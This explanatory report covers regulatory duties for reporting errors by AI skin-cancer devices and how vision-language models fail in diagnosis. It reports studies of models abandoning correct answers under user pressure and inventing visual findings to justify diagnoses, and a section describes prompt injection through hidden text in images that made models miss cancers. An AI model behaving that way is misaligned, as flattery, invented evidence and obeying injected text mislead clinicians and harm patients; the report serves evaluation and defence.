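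*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025), from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains new rules for surveillance after sale that took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. A wrong result from a diagnostic device, including a false negative, is an incident if it supports a clinical decision. The incident is serious if it led to death or a serious deterioration in health, or could have done so in different circumstances. A missed melanoma that led to the patient's discharge could easily qualify as serious.

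The maker has to report serious incidents, and MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* gives these limits.

| Event | Latest report after the maker becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 calendar days |
| Death, or a serious deterioration in health that the maker's risk analysis did not anticipate | 10 calendar days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 calendar days |

The time limit for reporting an incident to the regulator starts when the maker learns of it. If a biopsy confirms a missed melanoma on 1 March but the hospital doesn't tell the maker until 20 March, a 15-day limit ends on 4 April. If the hospital never shares the result, the maker may never have to report it. An agreement to share biopsy results therefore affects what the regulator learns as well as what the maker can measure.

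The maker has to send an initial report within the limit, even if the panel hasn't reached its conclusions and the cause is unknown. It must then send a final report when it finishes investigating, but the law sets no deadline for that. MHRA also requires a report if the same event could cause serious harm next time, even when medical intervention prevented harm this time. That could include a melanoma that only the second reader caught.

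MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* lists melanoma apps whose inaccurate results could stop someone from seeking expert advice. It also covers use outside the instructions, such as a triage tool that misses a diagnosis after staff ignore a disclaimer. So if a classifier misses a cancer on a part of the body that its instructions exclude, the maker can't assume that only the hospital has to deal with it.

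No classifier catches every cancer, so makers also have to watch for trends. They set limits in advance and report a significant increase in the number or severity of incidents. MHRA's examples include a rise in false negatives above the rate stated in the instructions. For a device with a stated sensitivity of 95%, ten misses in 200 melanomas would be expected, whereas 20 would call for a trend report. The maker may still have to report individual misses as serious incidents, and MHRA advises reporting when in doubt.

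If the maker acts to reduce a risk of death or serious harm from a device already in use, it has to tell MHRA and send a safety notice to customers. Such actions can include a software update, new instructions or advice to follow up discharged patients. The maker normally sends MHRA a draft of the notice first and can issue it if MHRA doesn't reply within five days. It can issue an urgent notice immediately.

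Makers of class IIa devices must update a safety report at least every two years, and makers of class IIb and III devices must do so at least every year. DERM was in class IIa when its certificate was issued in June 2022. The MHRA can see these reports on request, but the rules do not require makers to publish them. The rules do not cover classifiers that a hospital builds for its own use.

### Reporting duties in the EU and the United States

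Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has the same basic limits of two, ten and 15 days. The EU's AI Act will later add requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that they now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment.

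One of the Act's postponed duties, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Some of the Act's other requirements overlap with the device rules, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the device rules are enough. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making those rules the primary framework for medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains.

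In the United States, device makers generally have 30 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. They have only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

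The FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the maker will test them. A maker could include a threshold change for new phones in the plan, then make that change without a new application if the tests met the agreed standard. The hospital would still need a new baseline. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect and respond to a decline, but the request created no new duties.

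The FDA publishes reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE. If it contains few reports about a skin classifier, that is weak evidence that the classifier is safe, because a missed melanoma can appear there only if the patient is eventually diagnosed, someone connects the diagnosis with the earlier benign label, and the maker or hospital reports it.

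## How language models fail differently

A patient can send a photograph of a mole to a general-purpose chatbot as easily as to a skin cancer app. The chatbot can name any disease and explain its answer. It can also describe signs that aren't in the photograph, answer without using the photograph, or drop a correct answer because the patient disagrees. Checking its answers against confirmed diagnoses and testing it with edited images can reveal these errors, as they can for a classifier. The model's confidence is a less reliable sign of error, especially when the model states it in words.

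### The same lesion in three systems

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. A vision-language model also accepts images. Its image encoder turns the photograph into numbers, which the language part processes together with the prompt, the text that the user and developer supply.

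Suppose a GP refers a patient with a brown patch on her back. A classifier receives the dermoscopic image, a language model receives only the GP's letter, and a vision-language model receives the photograph, the letter and a question.

| | Classifier | Language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One image | The letter and the question | The image, the letter and the question |
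| Answer | A score for each diagnosis on a fixed list | Free text | Free text |
| Confidence | Class probabilities | Token probabilities, or a rating in words | Token probabilities, or a rating in words |
| Common causes of change | Cameras, patients, the maker's updates | Letters, prompts, the provider's updates | All of these |

The language model can't find a sign that the GP left out of the letter. The vision-language model might, and unlike the classifier, it can answer "scar" even if nobody listed scars as a category.

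Free-text answers are harder to score. Dolphin and Knowles had to match three models' answers to a list of 370 skin conditions. Their software matched every diagnosis from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but only 89.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to use more specific names. They counted unmatched answers as wrong, and estimate that this lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about five percentage points on their strictest measure. A hospital that scored answers this way could record a fall in accuracy after an update that changed only the model's vocabulary.

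Extra information doesn't always help. When Dolphin and Knowles added details such as age, symptoms and body site, the share of comparisons in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a condition that at least one of two dermatologists had listed rose from 57% to 64%. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the share fell from 68% to 65%, though with only 78 cases, a drop that small could easily be chance.

Token probabilities can replace class probabilities if the provider returns them. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, averaged the log-probabilities of the L tokens in each possible answer:

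score = (1/L) Σ_t ln p(token t)

Suppose "benign" is one token with a probability of 0.30, and "malignant" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90. The average log probability for "malignant" is (ln 0.50 + ln 0.90) ÷ 2 = −0.40, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. Its share of the total is 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.30), or 69%. Multiplying the two token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms would give 0.45 and a share of 60%. Because the result depends on how each model divides words into tokens, a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

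### Invented findings

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model. The model labelled a photograph of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma, citing a "pearly or waxy" appearance that the lesion didn't have. When the researchers covered the lesion in 200 photographs, the model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma.

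A classifier would also label a covered lesion, because softmax gives it no way to abstain. But unlike a language model, it can't invent a finding that makes the label more convincing to a doctor.

Prompting MedGemma to describe the visible features before making a diagnosis raised its abstention rate on 200 hidden lesions from 12% to 72%. The model still diagnosed the other 56.

Some language models describe images that nobody sent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images in 20 subject areas without providing the images. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions common in tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including skin photographs, 200 times each,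 again without providing the images. Melanoma was among its most common answers.

These models date from 2025. Newer ones may do better, but Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version could also have a higher rate than the one it replaced. If an upload fails, the model could therefore give a detailed diagnosis with no error message. The software should confirm that the image arrived before it shows any answer.

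### Answers that don't depend on the image

A vision-language model can also ignore an image it has received. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered yes whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but when the researchers swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer, those models kept about half of their originally correct answers. A model that relied only on the image and read it correctly would have changed them all.

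A medical model that received only the questions was right 55.3% of the time, better than two of the models that also received the X-rays. On questions that needed the image, the best vision-language model beat this question-only model by 10.4% in balanced accuracy.

High accuracy without images can mean that the answers are easy to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when tested without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

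Other tests are harder to answer without the image. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B from 53.9% to 36.5% on questions where random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 40% of its advantage over guessing. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), accuracy without images fell close to chance, and MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen". When an image is missing, one model can therefore wrongly report that nothing is abnormal, while another reports a cancer without evidence.

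A hospital can run a swap test without access to the model's internals. Suppose a model refers 20 of 100 harmless moles when each photograph comes with its own letter, but 70 when the team pairs the same photographs with letters written for patients with melanoma. The photographs haven't changed, so the letters caused the extra 50 referrals. Some influence is reasonable, because a letter may report bleeding or rapid growth, but a reassuring letter might make the model miss a melanoma in the same way.

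### Correct answers that change under pressure

Models can abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four open vision-language models 400 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user argued for the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a made-up prescription with the wrong diagnosis.

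Under the main set of instructions, the models abandoned 5,195 of 6,488 correct answers, or 80.1%. The rate ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. Across all conversations, about two-thirds of the changes came after the user's first objection.

The prescription had opposite effects on different models. With one script, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of abandoning correct answers from 45.9% to 89.6%. With another, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.7% to 50.9%. A hospital therefore can't assume that test results for one model apply to another.

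Small changes to the instructions also affected the rates. The researchers added a statement that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect real care. In conversations without any document, using one script, this lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.8% to 47.3% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 91.1% to 98.1%.

All four models were small, and larger ones may be less sycophantic. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) compared 16 models and found that GPT-4o was highly robust, while medically trained models tended to be highly sycophantic and have low accuracy.

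In a skin clinic, the pressure might come from a sentence such as "my last doctor said this was just a mole". The team can test for this by sending the model the same photographs of proven melanomas with and without that sentence. It should test facts such as recent growth separately, because they ought to affect the answer.

### Instructions hidden in an image

A classifier may use writing beside a lesion as a shortcut, but only a vision-language model can follow instructions in it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden instructions made all four tested models miss more cancers. Only three of the 18 images were photographs of melanomas, so the study gives little evidence of how large the risk is in a skin clinic.

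EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden, describes a related study of tissue images in which ordinary text in the picture could distort a model's judgement, even if nobody intended harm. DERM's rule against marks and stickers in images would be just as useful for a vision-language model.

A second automated reading may not catch an error in the first. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested a dermatology system that retrieved similar past cases and passed them to a vision-language model for a final answer. When the photographs contained misleading text, the retrieved cases and the model often pointed to the same wrong answer. This happened in 43% or 71% of the cases with at least one error, depending on whether the system cropped the photograph before retrieval. Comparing the two results can't flag those cases. A separate text detector caught 83%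 of the altered photographs, at a threshold that also flagged about 5% of ordinary ones.

### Errors that classifiers and language models share

Vision-language models also learn shortcuts. Janizek and colleagues used concept vectors to examine OpenFlamingo, an open model, and found that blue and purple skin markings seemed to raise its probability of "malignant". They confirmed this by adding such markings to generated skin images. When they put worked examples in the prompt, the effect disappeared on light skin but remained on dark skin. This shortcut therefore depended on the prompt, whereas a classifier's shortcuts stay the same until someone changes the network.

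Another version of OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of cancer to lesions shown on a face or scalp than to lesions on plain skin. This difference could lead to missed cancers, and a test of overall accuracy might not reveal it.

A model that can name any disease isn't necessarily good at recognising unfamiliar ones. In one collection, MedGemma labelled nearly every case of lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease, as basal cell carcinoma, although it described lupus in detail when Wang and colleagues asked it to. MedGemma's accuracy was 46.9% on a collection it had trained on and 13.4% on a collection of neglected tropical diseases from West Africa, but the two figures are hard to compare because the collections have different lists of diagnoses.

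MedGemma's image encoder scored higher without the language part, at 55.4% and 26.5% on the same collections. So the encoder's features can contain information that the full model fails to use, and a check on those features could find no problem even when the written answers are wrong.

A change of hospital also reduces accuracy. One version of Paul and colleagues' system had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on Brazilian photographs and 0.70 on Argentine ones. That version could retrieve only Brazilian cases, much as a classifier may have trained on images from only one hospital.

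### Why stated confidence can't select cases for referral

In a September 2026 study, Dolphin and Knowles tested whether a model's own confidence rating could identify the cases that need a doctor. They used photographs from SCIN, a public collection of pictures people took of their own skin problems. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each gave up to three diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each from one to five. Dermatologists had rated their confidence in their own diagnoses on the same scale.

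The diagnoses were fairly good. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, matched the leading diagnosis of two dermatologists in 68 of 234 comparisons, and a third dermatologist did so in 67. On the easiest measure, which accepted any diagnosis that either of the two had listed, the third dermatologist scored 74% and the model 68%.

The confidence ratings were much less useful. On 318 cases, the models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. Dolphin and Knowles measured difficulty by how confident the dermatologists had been. The correlation between this measure and the models' confidence was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation. The correlation was 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini.

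Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 cases, and the model gives 850 of them a rating of four and 150 a rating of five. If the clinic refers every case rated below four, it refers nobody. If it refers every case rated below five, it refers 850 patients, and no threshold would let it refer a number in between.

When the researchers pooled all the diagnoses, the ones the models rated higher agreed more often with the dermatologists. Of the diagnoses rated five, 67% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's had been listed by at least one dermatologist. Some of this pattern probably comes from the models giving lower ratings to their second and third choices, and that difference doesn't help a clinic decide which patients to refer.

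The study used dermatologists' opinions rather than biopsies, and SCIN contains many rashes and infections, so the results can't show how often the models would miss a melanoma. The study also left out the providers' most expensive models. Before relying on a newer model's ratings, a clinic would need to show that they identify errors.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A team can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, instead of asking for a rating. Counting different wordings as different answers would exaggerate the disagreement, because "seborrhoeic keratosis" and "a harmless seborrhoeic wart" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, then applies the entropy formula used in dropout sampling, −Σ p ln p, to the share of answers in each group. *VIHD* (2026), for example, automates the grouping with a language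 model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

Suppose a model answers ten times about each of two melanomas.

| | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Melanoma | Mole | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Lesion B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 would send A to a dermatologist, although its most common answer is harmless. It would accept B, whose answers are all wrong in the same way. Asking the model 100 times wouldn't reveal the error if it gave the same answer every time.

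Paul and colleagues asked two models five times about each of 344 skin photographs. They counted a stable error when the most common answer was wrong and at least four of the five answers agreed. Stable errors occurred in 6% of cases with ordinary photographs and 18% after the researchers blurred or compressed them, while balanced accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.66. Cancers and other lesions were almost equally common, so balanced accuracy was close to overall accuracy, and stable errors therefore rose from about a quarter of all errors to about half. This made repeated sampling less useful for detecting errors on the degraded photographs.

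*UniVRSE* (2025) explains that semantic entropy is less reliable for medical images than for text because strong expectations from language make the models overconfident. Consistent answers may even mean that a model isn't using the image. According to *PSF-Med* (2026), MedGemma-27B gave the same answer with and without the image 84% to 89% of the time, which may partly explain why rewording the question seldom changed its answers.

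Newer methods also vary the image. *VIHD* compares ordinary answers with answers given while part of the image information is masked. A hospital can more simply send a blank picture with the same question. If the model calls lesion B a mole ten times with the photograph and ten times with the blank picture, the agreement is no reason to trust the answer. The blank-picture test won't find a melanoma that the model examined and consistently mistook for a mole.

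### Why written reasoning is a poor record

A vision-language model can explain its answer in fluent medical language, but the explanation may not list what actually determined the answer, so a doctor who uses it as a check could be misled. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by choosing tokens that are likely to follow. If the diagnosis comes first, the rest of the text may simply justify it.

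Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without an image. In 385 conversations in Ahmed and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that a false prescription was not good evidence while its own answer was still right. It later switched to the wrong answer in 77% of those conversations. In 116 replies across the study's main conversations, it both rejected the prescription and adopted the prescription's answer.

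The reasoning a language model writes before its answer can influence that answer, but it may still be false. *HIVE* (2026) describes a case from the ISIC archive in which an accurate description of a benign lesion led to a wrong diagnosis of cancer, while a description with an invented blood-vessel pattern led to the correct diagnosis. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have missed the invented pattern.

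A better test is to change the evidence given in the model's explanation. If the explanation for a melanoma answer is an irregular border, the team can smooth the border in a copy of the photograph and check whether the answer changes.

### Which checks carry over

Rerunning a fixed set of images is still worthwhile, but the team should no longer expect identical answers. If a model recommends referral in 70% of its answers about a particular melanoma, two runs will disagree 42% of the time even when nothing has changed. The team should instead ask about each image several times and compare referral rates. It should do this after every change to the prompt or model, and at regular intervals in case the provider has changed something without notice.

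| Check | For a vision-language model | What to change or watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed diagnoses and second reads | Carries over | Turn free text into a diagnosis and a referral decision before counting errors |
| Image quality checks | Carries over | Confirm that the image arrived, and look for writing in it |
| Edited images | Carries over | Add blank images, swapped images and misleading letters |
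| Repeat photographs | Carries over | Keep the wording the same, then test changes of wording separately |
| Fixed test images | Needs changing | Compare rates over repeated answers, not single answers |
| Tests for changes in the stream | Needs changing | Track letters, prompts and model versions as well as images |
| Maximum softmax probability | Needs changing | Use token probabilities if available, and test them on confirmed diagnoses |
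| Agreement between repeated answers | Needs changing | Group answers by meaning, and expect to miss consistent errors |
| Feature distances and concept vectors | Needs changing | Requires access to the network, so it fails if the provider returns only text |
| Confidence stated in words | Fails for choosing referrals | Ratings hardly varied with difficulty in the September 2026 study |
| Accuracy estimated from stated confidence | Fails | Ratings can stay high when accuracy falls |
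| Reading the model's explanation | Fails as proof of how it decided | Use the explanation to choose which image edits to test |
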